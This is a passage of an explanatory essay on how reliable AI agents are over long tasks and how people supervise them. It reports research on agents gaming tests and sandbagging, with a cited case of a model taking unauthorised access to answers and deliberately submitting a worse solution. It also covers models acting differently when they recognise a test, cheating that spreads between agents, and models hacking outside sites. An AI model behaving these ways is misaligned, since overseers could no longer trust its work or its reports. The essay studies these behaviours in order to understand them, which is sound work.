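| 80% | 3 hours 13 minutes | 1 hour 31 minutes |
| 90% | 1 hour 31 minutes | 26 minutes |
| 99% | 9 minutes | 31 seconds |
| 99.9% | 52 seconds | Under 1 second |

The last figure shows that these curves can be extrapolated too far, since no meaningful task takes a person less than a second. Even the 99% figures depend on the choice of curve, which the data cannot settle. Ord reports that METR's log-logistic curve fits slightly better than the Weibull and gives a 99% horizon 20 times as long. For the agent in the table, that would be about ten minutes instead of 31 seconds. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull because it seemed more plausible before anyone looked at the data, but he concludes that 99% horizons are "deeply uncertain". If two-minute tasks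 are nearly as hard for AI as 30-minute tasks, as Fithian's results suggest, then shortening a command may raise the success rate less than any of these smooth curves implies.

The falling hazard rate also has two possible explanations. Agents might become more dependable once they are well into a task, for instance because they have found an approach that works. Or the tasks might differ in difficulty, as GPT-5's results suggest. The hazard rates come from comparing success rates on tasks of different lengths, without a record of when each agent went wrong. Ord had already noted in 2025 that mixing easy and hard tasks would make the hazard rate appear to fall even if it were constant within each task. If the second explanation is right, an agent that has worked on the database for six hours without trouble is probably on an easy job and has not become more dependable along the way.

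At the current rate of progress, agents would take years to do nearly always what they now do half the time. Hamilton's estimates of *k* barely changed as models improved. Newer models had a lower hazard rate throughout the task, which lengthens every horizon in the same proportion. With a constant hazard rate (*k* = 1), the 99% horizon reaches a given length about six doublings after the 50% horizon does. If growth continues at METR's rate of one doubling every 131 days, that takes a little over two years. With *k* at 0.6, it takes about ten doublings, or more than three and a half years at the same rate.

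### Running the same task five times

Time horizons combine many tasks into one curve, so they show little about whether an agent would handle the same command equally well the next time. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) set out to measure this in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. They drew on how engineers assess aircraft, nuclear reactors and cars to divide reliability into four dimensions. Consistency is whether an agent behaves the same way each time, and robustness is whether it copes with changed conditions. Predictability is whether its stated confidence indicates when it will fail, and safety is how limited the harm is when it does.

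Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that involve browsing the web, handling files and reasoning in several steps. In τ-bench, an agent serves simulated airline customers, issuing refunds and changing bookings. The team used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24. Each agent attempted every task five times.

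The main measure of consistency is the average over all tasks of (2*p* − 1)<sup>2</sup>, where *p* is the share of the five attempts at a task that succeeded. An agent scores 1 on a task if it succeeds all five times, 0.36 if it succeeds four times and 0.04 if it succeeds three times. An agent that fails all five times also scores 1, because the measure is designed to exclude how capable the agent is.

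Two agents that both succeed in 60% of their attempts can differ widely in consistency. If one always succeeds at 60% of tasks and always fails at the others, its consistency is 1, and a user can learn which tasks to give it. If the other succeeds three times out of five at every task, its consistency is 0.04, and the user can't predict which attempts will succeed. Rabanser and colleagues also compared the kinds of action an agent took in each attempt, the order of those actions, and how much the cost and time varied.

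The researchers measured **robustness** by dividing an agent's success rate under changed conditions by its normal success rate, with a maximum score of 1. To change the conditions, they made the agent's tools fail 20% of the time, changed the names and formats of data, and reworded each instruction in five ways. An agent that completes 80% of tasks as originally worded and 60% after rewording scores 0.75.

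For **predictability**, each agent stated its confidence *c*, from 0 to 1, after finishing a task. The overall measure is 1 minus the average of (*c* − *y*)<sup>2</sup>, where *y* is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. It reflects both calibration and discrimination. A calibrated agent is right 80% of the time when it is 80% confident. Discrimination is the chance that a randomly chosen success had a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen failure. An agent that gets 70% of merges right and claims to be 70% sure of every one is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help the user decide which merges to check.

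The **safety** score is 1 minus the product of the chance that the agent breaks a constraint and the average severity when it does. Minor violations count as 0.25, medium ones as 0.5 and severe ones as 1. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because good results elsewhere could hide a rare disaster. The safety score has some of the same weakness. An agent that makes minor violations in 8% of tasks scores 0.98, the same as one that makes severe violations in 2% of tasks, though a company would probably much prefer the first.

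| Dimension | What improved in newer models | What improved little or not at all |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | No steady gain across both benchmarks | Agents often failed at tasks they had completed in another attempt, and their costs varied widely |
| Robustness | Modest gains in handling reworded instructions (most models already coped with faulty tools and changed formats) | Many models still did worse when the wording changed |
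| Predictability | Calibration on both benchmarks, and discrimination on τ-bench | Discrimination on GAIA, which got worse in some of the newest models |
| Safety | Fewer violations | Wrong charges and refunds were still the most common violation |

Overall reliability improved only slightly over the 24 months, even though accuracy rose a lot. Reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and almost absent on GAIA, whose open-ended tasks leave more ways to fail. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models know more ways of doing a task and so vary more between attempts. Most agents took similar kinds of action on each attempt but in a different sequence. Sequence matters when merging accounts, because it is unsafe to delete an account before copying its orders.

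When an agent's consistency is low, one successful trial is weak evidence that the next will succeed. If an agent succeeds at a task 80% of the time, at least one of five attempts will almost certainly succeed, but all five will succeed only 33% of the time. Many benchmarks report something like the chance of at least one success, as Pu and colleagues did in their experiment on missing information. That measure suits a user who can compare several drafts and keep the best, but not an agent that works directly on a live database, where it gets only one attempt.

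Measuring consistency remains informative even at high success rates, because an agent with a 90% success rate at every task has an underlying consistency of only 0.64. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge the objection that a capable enough agent would make separate measures of reliability redundant, and an agent that never fails is certainly consistent. Their findings are less certain for the newest models. The study ends in mid-2026 with models such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and its 26 customer-service tasks are too few to detect small improvements. It also tested each benchmark with only one harness and relied on a language model to judge violations.

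### How often OpenAI's researchers have to step in

OpenAI's November report estimated how many tasks agents completed without human help when doing real work for its research staff. These figures show more directly what happens when people give agents long commands, because the staff chose the tasks for their own purposes. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the report's main results.

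| Time the task would take a person | Completed without help, March 2026 | Completed without help, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success doubled for the shorter tasks and nearly tripled for the longer ones in seven months. OpenAI cautions that its researchers may have changed what they gave to agents, so the increase doesn't measure improvement in the agents alone. Success would rise even with the same model if researchers learned which tasks agents handle well, but the figures would understate the improvement if researchers gave agents harder tasks.

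The longer tasks take about twice as much human time as the shorter ones, so they allow a rough check on the constant-hazard model. Under that model, doubling a task's length squares the success rate, so 46% should fall to about 21%, but agents completed 35% of the longer tasks. In March the model would have predicted 5%, and agents completed 13%. Both results suggest a falling hazard rate, with *k* a little under 0.5. But they only weakly support the Weibull model, because researchers may give agents a long task only when they expect it to go smoothly.

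Success also depended heavily on the type of work. Between 1 August and 18 October, agents succeeded without help at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run and serve models. A user who knows only that a command would take a person three hours therefore can't tell whether an agent will probably complete it.

These rates are much lower than METR's horizons might suggest. In early 2026, by METR's estimate, Claude Opus 4.6 could complete half of 12-hour tasks, yet in October OpenAI's agents completed slightly less than half of two-to-four-hour tasks without help. The two figures are compatible because the models and tasks differ. METR's tasks come with complete instructions and need no knowledge of a particular company, whereas a researcher's request may leave out a great deal. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable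 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found a similar gap at Epoch AI, a research group. None of the six models that attempted real tasks from Epoch's work met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. They included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two highest-scoring models on Epoch's index of AI capabilities.

Agents achieve more when people help them. OpenAI's earlier report, *Research acceleration* (September 2026), found that success rates generally rose between January and July for tasks of several lengths. But over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. Counting every success would therefore overstate how often agents completed these tasks alone by more than a factor of two. The agent had not necessarily made a mistake when someone intervened, since researchers may also step in to add a missing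 detail or because they have changed their minds.

For the September figures, OpenAI used an AI agent to classify each session as a success or failure, and excluded sessions whose outcome was uncertain. If failures are harder to recognise than successes, as when an agent reports success and nobody checks, that exclusion makes the success rate too high. OpenAI changed its method for the November comparison, so the difference between the two reports' figures would not show how much human help contributed. The September report is still a reason to doubt that an agent will do as well overnight as it does during office hours. The researchers who stepped in were at their desks, but the user who asked for the accounts to be merged by Friday will be asleep for much of the time the agent is working.

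## Systems that pursue something other than the command

OpenAI counted a task as a failure regardless of the cause. But an agent that loses the customers' order histories may have tried to keep them and made a mistake, or it may have been working towards something else. The damage is the same either way, but whether to trust the agent with the next database depends on which it was.

In *Clarifying “AI Alignment”*, Christiano defines intent alignment by a system's motive, not its competence. He argues that more knowledge would make a well-meaning assistant's mistakes rarer but would not make the assistant more aligned.

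Christiano calls the definition "extremely imprecise", partly because it is unclear what it means for a machine to try. Christiano thinks it is a mistake to assume that a system tries to achieve whatever its training rewarded, because evolution selected people for reproductive success but people do not aim to maximise it. In practice, researchers have to infer a system's aim by finding situations in which different aims would lead to different actions.

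Intending an outcome and achieving it are separate, so there are four combinations.

| | The accounts end up as the user wanted | They do not |
|---|---|---|
| **The agent is trying to do what the user wants** | It merges the duplicates correctly | It misreads a date of birth and merges a father with his son |
| **The agent is trying to get a good score** | It merges the duplicates correctly, because that is the easiest way to score well | It alters the duplicate detector so that the count reads zero |

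Both cells in the left column describe the same behaviour. Nobody can tell them apart by looking at the accounts.

### Satisfying only the measure

Specification gaming happens when a system satisfies a measure of the user's intent but not the intent itself. Suppose a script flags any two accounts with the same name and postcode, and the user tells the agent to reduce the number of flagged pairs to zero. The agent could merge the duplicates, as the user intended. It could also delete one account from each pair, add a full stop to one of the names, or edit the script to always print zero. All of these produce the number the user asked for, and merging takes the most work.

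An agent that edits the script may have understood the command, and an explicit ban may not stop it. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems in which one of the visible tests expected a wrong answer, so every correct solution failed it. Vaid instructed them not to alter or bypass the tests or write code for particular test inputs, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task as specified. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed the test or report the fault, while a cheating agent might write code that returned the wrong answer only for the faulty test's input.

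Only 7% of agents using OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna cheated when they worked alone. Cheating was much more common when the instructions included a sentence saying that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. Of the agents that worked alone with this sentence, 30 of 68 cheated. Without it, 4 of 68 did, even though they worked in teams. The sentence described how the system measured success and left the ban on cheating in place. A user may therefore do better to ask for merged accounts than for a count of zero, although Vaid did not test that kind of rewording.

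A system can also learn the wrong aim even when nothing is wrong with the measure. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) recall a game-playing agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin but learned to run to the right, and a pneumonia detector that learned to recognise which hospital had taken an X-ray. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents in more than 100 sequences of tasks, observed them in over 250 unfamiliar environments, and found that salient features drive how the agents generalise. If every duplicate in an agent's training shared an email address, the agent might learn to eliminate shared email addresses, including those of married couples.

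### Why a clean test record is weak evidence of a good aim

Errors of skill tend to be scattered across jobs and to have no common cause. The agent might misread a date in one job and swap two fields in another. If it makes such errors in 1% of jobs, about ten of 1,000 test jobs will contain one, and the developer can estimate the rate from them.

Errors of aim are systematic, occurring when the system's aim and the command require different actions, which might never happen during testing. They may also depend on whether the system expects anyone to check. Suppose an agent cuts corners in 10% of jobs when it expects no check, and in none when it expects one. If it recognises 99% of tests as tests, it will cut corners in only one test job in 1,000, and has a 37% chance of completing 1,000 test jobs without a failure. If it expects no check in real use, it will cut corners in one job out of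 ten. More tests of the same kind would only give a more precise estimate of how the agent behaves in tests.

Models sometimes act differently when they recognise a test. Højmark and colleagues describe a case in which GPT-5.5 noticed that its user's preferences conflicted with a grader's in a task, treated this as a test, and wrote the code the user would prefer. They also cite Anthropic's report that Claude Mythos gained unauthorised access to the correct answers in one task, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". These are individual cases, and the researchers chose some because they were striking, so they do not show how often models do this.

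Copies of a model share its aims. A company that hires ten people is unlikely to hire ten with the same hidden motive, but ten copies of a model have identical weights (the numbers set during training). If one copy edits the detector whenever the count is slow to fall, the others will probably do the same in that situation, so running more copies doesn't average out the errors.

Copies of an agent can also share mistakes that come from a lack of skill, such as a rule that treats everyone with the same surname and postcode as one person. But the agent has no reason to hide that rule, so a tester who includes a few families in the test data will find it. It is much harder for testing to reveal an aim that depends on the agent being unobserved.

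A model can still be useful for checking agents that share its weights. In one experiment, Vaid had gpt-5.6-luna review the work of other agents that used the same model, and it approved only one of 172 cheats. A model that cheats when its task is to pass a test may catch cheating when its task is to review code.

### Models that side with their grader

Current models learn partly through reinforcement learning. A model attempts many tasks, a grader (usually automated) scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, investigated whether this training teaches models to pursue the grader's approval instead of what their users or developers want. They call this reward-seeking. It is hard to detect because a reward-seeking model and an aligned one behave the same way whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

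The researchers changed what a model believes about its grader to see whether its behaviour would change too. They used a language model to write thousands of documents, including news articles, memos and style guides, set in an imaginary world where the grader prefers one thing and the users or developers prefer the opposite. They trained one copy of the model on these documents and another on documents with the preferences swapped, then gave both the same tasks.

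Stating the preferences in the prompt would be simpler, but the model might not believe them or might suspect a test. The researchers also had to make the grader's preferences conflict with another party's. In early trials, where the documents described only one party's preferences, models tended to infer that the other parties shared them. A model might therefore have followed the grader's preferences to please its users.

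For any behaviour *f*, the basic measure of reward-seeking is

*R*(grader prefers *f*, others oppose it) − *R*(grader opposes *f*, others prefer it)

where *R* is the share of attempts in which the model does *f*. A positive result means that the model sides with the grader. To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please graders, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version had learned to please.

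They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. In one task, the model could complete the work only by breaking a promise to be honest with a supervisor. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Documents say the grader rewards completing the task | Documents say the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
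|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The later version kept its promise 91% of the time after learning from documents that honesty was beneficial. Someone who tested only that copy would have concluded that the model was fairly honest. Højmark and colleagues suspect that documents about honesty made all the copies somewhat more honest, so the differences between copies are more informative than the absolute rates.

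A similar trend appeared for harmless choices of programming style, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the tendency to side with the grader rose during training, while the outcomes of contests between other parties, such as users against leadership, changed little. The trend was stronger on some sets than others. A version of gpt-oss-120b that had been trained to cheat on tests shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the ordinary model.

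These results may not apply to the models people use now. o3 is an old model, the versions tested had no safety training, and all the tasks involved coding. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), a course project, tried to replicate the effect on Olmo 3 and did not find it. Olmo 3 is an open model whose developers published versions from before and after this kind of training. Reinforcement learning evidently does not always make a model favor what its grader rewards. One failed replication can't show whether the amount of training, the variety of tasks or the model itself explains the different result.

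### How training could favour the wrong aim

A trait becomes more common during training if it tends to bring higher scores. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, Apollo Research, 2026) develops this idea into a quantitative framework for the pressures that make a trait spread, and checks it on several models and training methods. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across many tasks, such as seeking reward.

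The earlier essay *Physics of RL* models mathematically how this could happen. Suppose a system gets 10,000 practice attempts in training. A skill that helps with only one kind of task gets 1,000 attempts of practice if the training is split evenly among ten kinds, but only ten if it is split among 1,000. Working out what the grader rewards might help with every kind, so that habit could benefit from all 10,000 attempts in both cases. In the essay's simulations, the rarer this reward-seeking was at the start, the more varied the training had to be for it to take over.

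The simulations assume that thinking about the grader helps on average, and that the habit carries over to new tasks at least as well as ordinary skills do. The essay calls several of its assumptions unrealistic and proposes experiments to test them. One reader pointed out that arithmetic is useful across many tasks without being reward-seeking. The argument gives a reason to expect general strategies to beat narrow ones, but developers would want many of those general strategies.

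Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes reward-seeking as one of a family of motives that training might favour about equally, and calls it "far from certain" that any of them will arise. It suggests that inoculation prompting could help a well-meaning model score nearly as well as models with these motives. This technique changes the instructions during training to narrow the gap between what developers ask for and what the grader rewards.

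If a model becomes a reward-seeker, more training may not fix this. Højmark and colleagues argue that penalising it for a bad action may only teach it that graders penalise that action in that situation. A model that predicts its grader correctly gets the highest reward, so training has nothing to correct. An agent penalised for editing duplicate detectors might stop editing them and delete accounts instead.

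### Cheating that spreads between agents

A company might test its agents one at a time and then run them as a team. Vaid found that working in a team can change agents' behaviour drastically. Vaid ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents, many of which could read a shared record of their teammates' work before submitting their own. In most of the experiments, the record labelled each submission as accepted or rejected. The table gives results for gpt-5.6-luna from several of the experiments. In every case, the instructions forbade cheating.

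| What the agent could see | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A cheat labelled as accepted | 94% |
| A cheat labelled by an AI reviewer, which rejected nearly all of them | 34% |
| An unlabelled cheat and a teammate's warning in the team chat | 20% |
| An accepted cheat and the same warning | 82% |

If failures were independent, the 7% rate measured among lone agents would mean about seven cheats in a team of 100. With one accepted cheat in the record, the number could be above 90. Catching the cheat afterwards helps only partly. When the record included a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance, 68% of agents still copied the cheat, compared with 96% when the acceptance stood.

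Vaid also arranged agents in networks of 256, in which each could see the previous work of six neighbours, and planted one unlabelled cheat. On the first problem, the share of cheating agents rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds, but only to 12% if honest agents posted warnings. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for other agents. When the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. Cheating lasted longer within a single conversation, where 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record.

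It is unclear whether these are errors of aim. An agent that takes an accepted cheat as permission may be wrong about what its user wants, which is an error of competence under Christiano's definition. Some agents cited the acceptance as their reason, and a note admitting that the test was faulty cut copying by gpt-4.1 from 86% to 44%. But permission can't be the whole explanation, because most agents also copied a cheat when the record labelled it rejected. Vaid suggests that the record also gave the agents a method, since every correct solution had failed and the cheat showed them code that passed.

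Models also differ a great deal. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. This result may not hold for every Anthropic model or every task, since Vaid notes that Hu and colleagues, using a different set-up, found that Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did. Vaid's experiments also used only programming problems with a faulty test, and most began with a planted cheat, so they do not show how often cheating would start in ordinary work.

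For the customer accounts, the obvious precaution is a check that the agents can't see. Vaid recommends that a system accept work only after it passes hidden tests. The user could let the agents see the duplicate count, then compare the order histories with the backup before any agent's method goes into the shared record as a success.

### Well-meaning systems and catastrophic plans

Real incidents are often hard to classify as errors of aim or errors of skill. OpenAI and Anthropic have both admitted that their models hacked outside sites during internal cybersecurity tests. According to *Tracing the rogue ideology of the frontier labs to their product choices* (Sam, 2026), some people take the hacks as a sign that the models are close to escaping control, and others blame careless security at the companies.

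Critics of Christiano's split go further and question whether the line can be drawn. A system that learns what people want by watching them, but makes badly wrong assumptions about human behaviour, may infer a completely mistaken goal and pursue it very skilfully. Carey's system with the sign error is an example. Such a system is trying to do what its user wants, in the sense that it would describe its goal that way, but its actions may have nothing to do with the user's wishes. The critics ask at what point being wrong about the user's goal becomes pursuing a different goal. They suspect the answer depends on how an observer chooses to interpret the algorithm.

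Christiano accepts that an AI with good intentions could still cause a disaster. *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* includes building an unaligned AI among the mistakes an aligned AI might make. In the debate that followed, he replied that errors of motive and errors of competence are still different problems, and that separating them lets researchers work on each and compare their importance. He also conceded that he should not have used a definition to imply that competence was less urgent.

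Some writers prefer the term "outcome alignment", which means that a system's effects, and not just its intentions, match what people want. This is closer to what the owner of a customer database cares about. But under this definition, almost any improvement in ability counts as an improvement in alignment, including a better memory for postcodes, so it doesn't distinguish an agent that failed because it lacked skill from one that failed because it had the wrong aim.

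A well-meaning agent with a false belief can fail as systematically as one with a bad aim, and all its copies can share the belief. But it has no motive to behave better under observation, so sufficiently varied tests have a reasonable chance of exposing the error. An agent that conceals its aim can defeat even varied tests. Good motives therefore make test results more trustworthy, but they do not guarantee that the agent is safe.

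Defenders of the split add that a well-meaning system would know it might be wrong, and would avoid large, irreversible effects until it understood people better. They admit that it could still make a catastrophic plan, but they would be surprised if it did. The critics answer that a system needs to know what people value before it can judge which effects are large or irreversible. For example, the accounts agent might merge Anna and Tom Reid's accounts and consider this harmless because it can separate them again from a backup. But the merge lets Tom read Anna's entire order history, and restoring the backup would not undo what he learned.

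## How well people supervise systems that mostly work

An agent with a mistaken aim does less damage if somebody notices in time, and many organisations count on a person to do so. Pan and colleagues studied 86 deployed AI systems in 26 fields, and 74% relied mainly on human evaluation, according to *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026). But people find it hard to supervise a system that rarely fails, a problem that arose in factories, cockpits and power plants decades before AI agents.

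### What automation leaves for the person

The classic account is Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), about chemical plants and other industrial processes. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, who watches the computer handle normal running and takes over when something goes wrong. Automation therefore removes the easy parts of the job, and the operator must do the hard parts with less practice and less knowledge of what is happening.

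Operators' skills fade without practice. An experienced operator can move a process smoothly to a new level with a few adjustments, while a novice makes it swing back and forth around the target. After years of only watching, an expert may control the plant like a novice. Knowledge of how the plant behaves fades too, since people best remember what they use often. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of 1983 depended on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would never acquire.

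Operators also need to know the current state of the process. Those who ran plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who responds to an alarm may have to act before they know this. A user woken by the accounts agent at 3 a.m. has the same problem. They may not have merged an account by hand for a year, and they don't know which of the 2,000 changes the agent has already made. The fault also makes the work harder than usual, so Bainbridge argued that the operator needs more skill and a lighter workload than average.

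Watching for faults is no easier. Bainbridge cites vigilance studies in which even highly motivated people could not pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display where little happens. An alarm can detect faults instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm breaks. Making operators keep a log doesn't guarantee attention, because people can copy down numbers without taking them in. And if the company installed the computer because it makes better decisions than a person, the operator is poorly placed to judge when it is wrong.

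Bainbridge suggested that operators run the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator. Automatic systems should also fail obviously, because a controller that compensates for a developing fault can hide it until the fault is beyond control. Similarly, an agent that finds a way around every database error may hide that the disk is filling up. The most successful automated systems may need the most operator training, because their operators get the least practice.

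### Awareness, complacency and skill

A supervisor can fail in several ways, and the remedies differ. One is poor situation awareness, which means failing to perceive what is going on, understand what it means or predict what will happen next. Another is complacency, which means failing to check a system because it usually works. A third is loss of skill, which means no longer being able to do the task, even with full attention and good information.

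| Problem | What happens with the customer accounts | What might help |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of situation awareness | The user comes back from lunch and can't tell which accounts the agent has merged | A clear display of the current state, and time to study it before acting |
| Complacency | The display shows that the agent is merging members of the same family, but the user doesn't look | A duty to inspect a few merges chosen at random |
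| Loss of skill | The user sees a bad merge but has forgotten how to separate two order histories | Regular practice by hand |

The problems can worsen one another, since a user who stops looking will soon lose track of what the agent has done. NASA training slides distinguish failing to notice that something is wrong from failing to understand what is wrong. An alarm helps people notice a problem, but someone who has lost track may still be unable to explain it.

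In *The Human Side of Automation*, a report on air defence for the US Army, Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2005) sort the difficulties of supervisory control mainly into lost situation awareness and skill decay. The report covers the Patriot missile system, which successfully engaged ballistic missiles in both Gulf wars in a fully automatic mode that operators only monitored. Patriot also fired on friendly forces an "unacceptable" number of times. Hawley and colleagues attribute this to the system misclassifying what it was tracking, and operator monitoring did not prevent those errors.

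### Experiments on complacency and takeover

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence that complacency affects performance. Forty people flew a simulated aircraft on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic routine checked for malfunctions, some of which it missed. The share it caught stayed constant for some participants, at either a high or a low level, and switched between the two levels every ten minutes for others.

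After about 20 minutes, people using the routine whose reliability stayed constant were substantially worse at noticing the malfunctions it missed. Its consistency, as well as its good performance, seems to have encouraged them to stop checking. But when participants only had to monitor, they detected malfunctions very efficiently, however reliable the routine was. Complacency in this experiment therefore depended on having other tasks that competed for attention. This is a problem for office work, because people give an agent a long task mainly so they can do something else in the meantime.

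Experience may not make people much better at supervising automation. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a research review, found complacency in both experts and novices and concluded that simple practice does not overcome it. The review also covers automation bias, in which people miss a problem because a decision aid did not report it, or follow the aid's bad advice. Neither training nor instructions prevented this bias, which affected both teams and individuals.

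In 1995 Endsley and Kiris studied how people take over when automation fails. Participants did a navigation task with help from an expert system, an early kind of AI program, which then failed. Those with poor situation awareness took longer to make decisions after the failure. The loss of awareness depended heavily on how much control the participants had kept. The most likely cause was a shift from active to passive processing, since watching a program choose a route doesn't require the same thought as choosing one. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) reported an experiment with 30 people, who recovered less well from a failure if the automation had been carrying out the task for them.

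In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defend a meta-analysis that several of them published in 2014. It covered 18 experiments, mostly on students. It ranked the systems in each experiment by how automated they were, then measured how consistently each outcome rose or fell with that rank. A score of +1 means that the outcome always rose with automation, and −1 means that it always fell.

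| Outcome | Experiments | Average correlation with more automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after the automation failed | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as participants rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

Wickens and colleagues call this trade-off the lumberjack effect, since taller trees fall harder. The scores measure how consistent the pattern is, not how much worse people did, so a score of −0.34 could occur with a small loss or a disastrous one. Individual results varied widely. The experiment by Endsley and Kiris scored −0.84 for both performance after failure and situation awareness, while several others found no effect.

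The trade-off was sharpest in six experiments that compared systems that only supplied information with systems that also chose or carried out actions. The scores were +0.68 for normal performance and −0.90 for performance after a failure. This comparison is the most relevant because an intent-level command has the agent both choose and carry out actions. But only two of the six experiments seem to have measured performance after a failure, so the −0.90 is uncertain.

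Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested whether expert operators show the same trade-off in a full simulator of a nuclear power plant. Crews worked through test procedures either manually or guided by a computer system with one of three degrees of automation. More automation did not make crews worse at dealing with a valve that failed to close, and it improved their situation awareness on the study's measure.

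Wickens and colleagues replied that the valve was part of the plant and that the automation itself kept working. An aid that works may well help people deal with a fault elsewhere. They also objected that the awareness measure tested whether operators knew which readings mattered, but not whether they knew what the readings were. The operators reported feeling more out of the loop with more automation. Eight crews in each condition may also have been too few to detect a difference in performance. Wickens and colleagues conceded that it is still unclear how large the effect is among experts in real work. The laboratory results are therefore a better guide for someone whose agent has silently gone wrong than for an engineer whose agent is helping to diagnose a broken server.

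### The Valley of Dangerous Complacency

Alignment theorists call this problem the "Valley of Dangerous Complacency" when it involves much more capable systems. Users may be tempted to stop checking a system that is right 99% of the time, although the stakes require something like 99.999999% accuracy.

A more reliable agent can leave more mistakes in the finished work than a less reliable one if people relax their checking enough. Suppose an agent gets 90% of merges right, and a user who checks 2,000 of them catches nine mistakes in ten. The table uses invented rates of checking to show what might happen as the agent improves and the user checks less carefully.

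| Merges the agent gets right | Mistakes made | Share the user catches | Mistakes left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 200 | 90% | 20 |
| 97% | 60 | 20% | 48 |
| 99% | 20 | 0% | 20 |
| 99.9% | 2 | 0% | 2 |

The customers are worst off with the agent that is right 97% of the time. The 99% agent leaves them no better off than the 90% agent, although it saves the user days of checking. With the 99.9% agent, a user who never checks gets a better result than a careful user got from the 90% agent. How reliable a system must be to get past this dip in results depends on how much harm its errors do. Two wrong merges are tolerable if someone can undo them, but two unrecoverable errors in a hospital's drug records might not be.

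### How people supervise Claude Code

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions to find out how much freedom people give agents in ordinary use. Some came from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, where the researchers could follow a session from start to finish. The rest came from Anthropic's public API, which other companies use to build their own agents. There the researchers could see only individual tool calls, such as running a command or sending a message, and sampled 998,481 of them. Claude classified the data because privacy rules stopped the researchers from reading it themselves.

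Claude Code works alone for about 45 seconds in the median turn, measured from when Claude starts work to when it stops. The longest turns grew between October 2025 and January 2026, when the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes, before falling somewhat. The rise did not jump when new models came out, so Anthropic thinks better models were not the only cause. Users may also have come to trust the tool or given it more ambitious work.

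By default, Claude Code asks its user to approve each action. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it act without any approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for those with 750 sessions. Experienced users also stopped Claude partway through more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

On the public API, people had some involvement in 87% of tool calls for the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but only 67% for highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. This may be because approving each step becomes impractical when there are many, or because experienced users, who tend to grant more freedom, also set harder tasks. Both percentages are upper limits, because Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none.

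Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic identified the most common reasons for both kinds of stop from 500,000 completed turns and 500,000 interruptions.

| Why Claude stopped | Share | Why people interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | To correct Claude or give it technical details it lacked | 32% |
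| To collect test results or other clues to a problem | 21% | Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To ask for passwords or other access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or fail to stop when it should. Claude asks more questions about harder work, which is a sign of some awareness of its own uncertainty, but the figures don't measure whether it asks about the right things.

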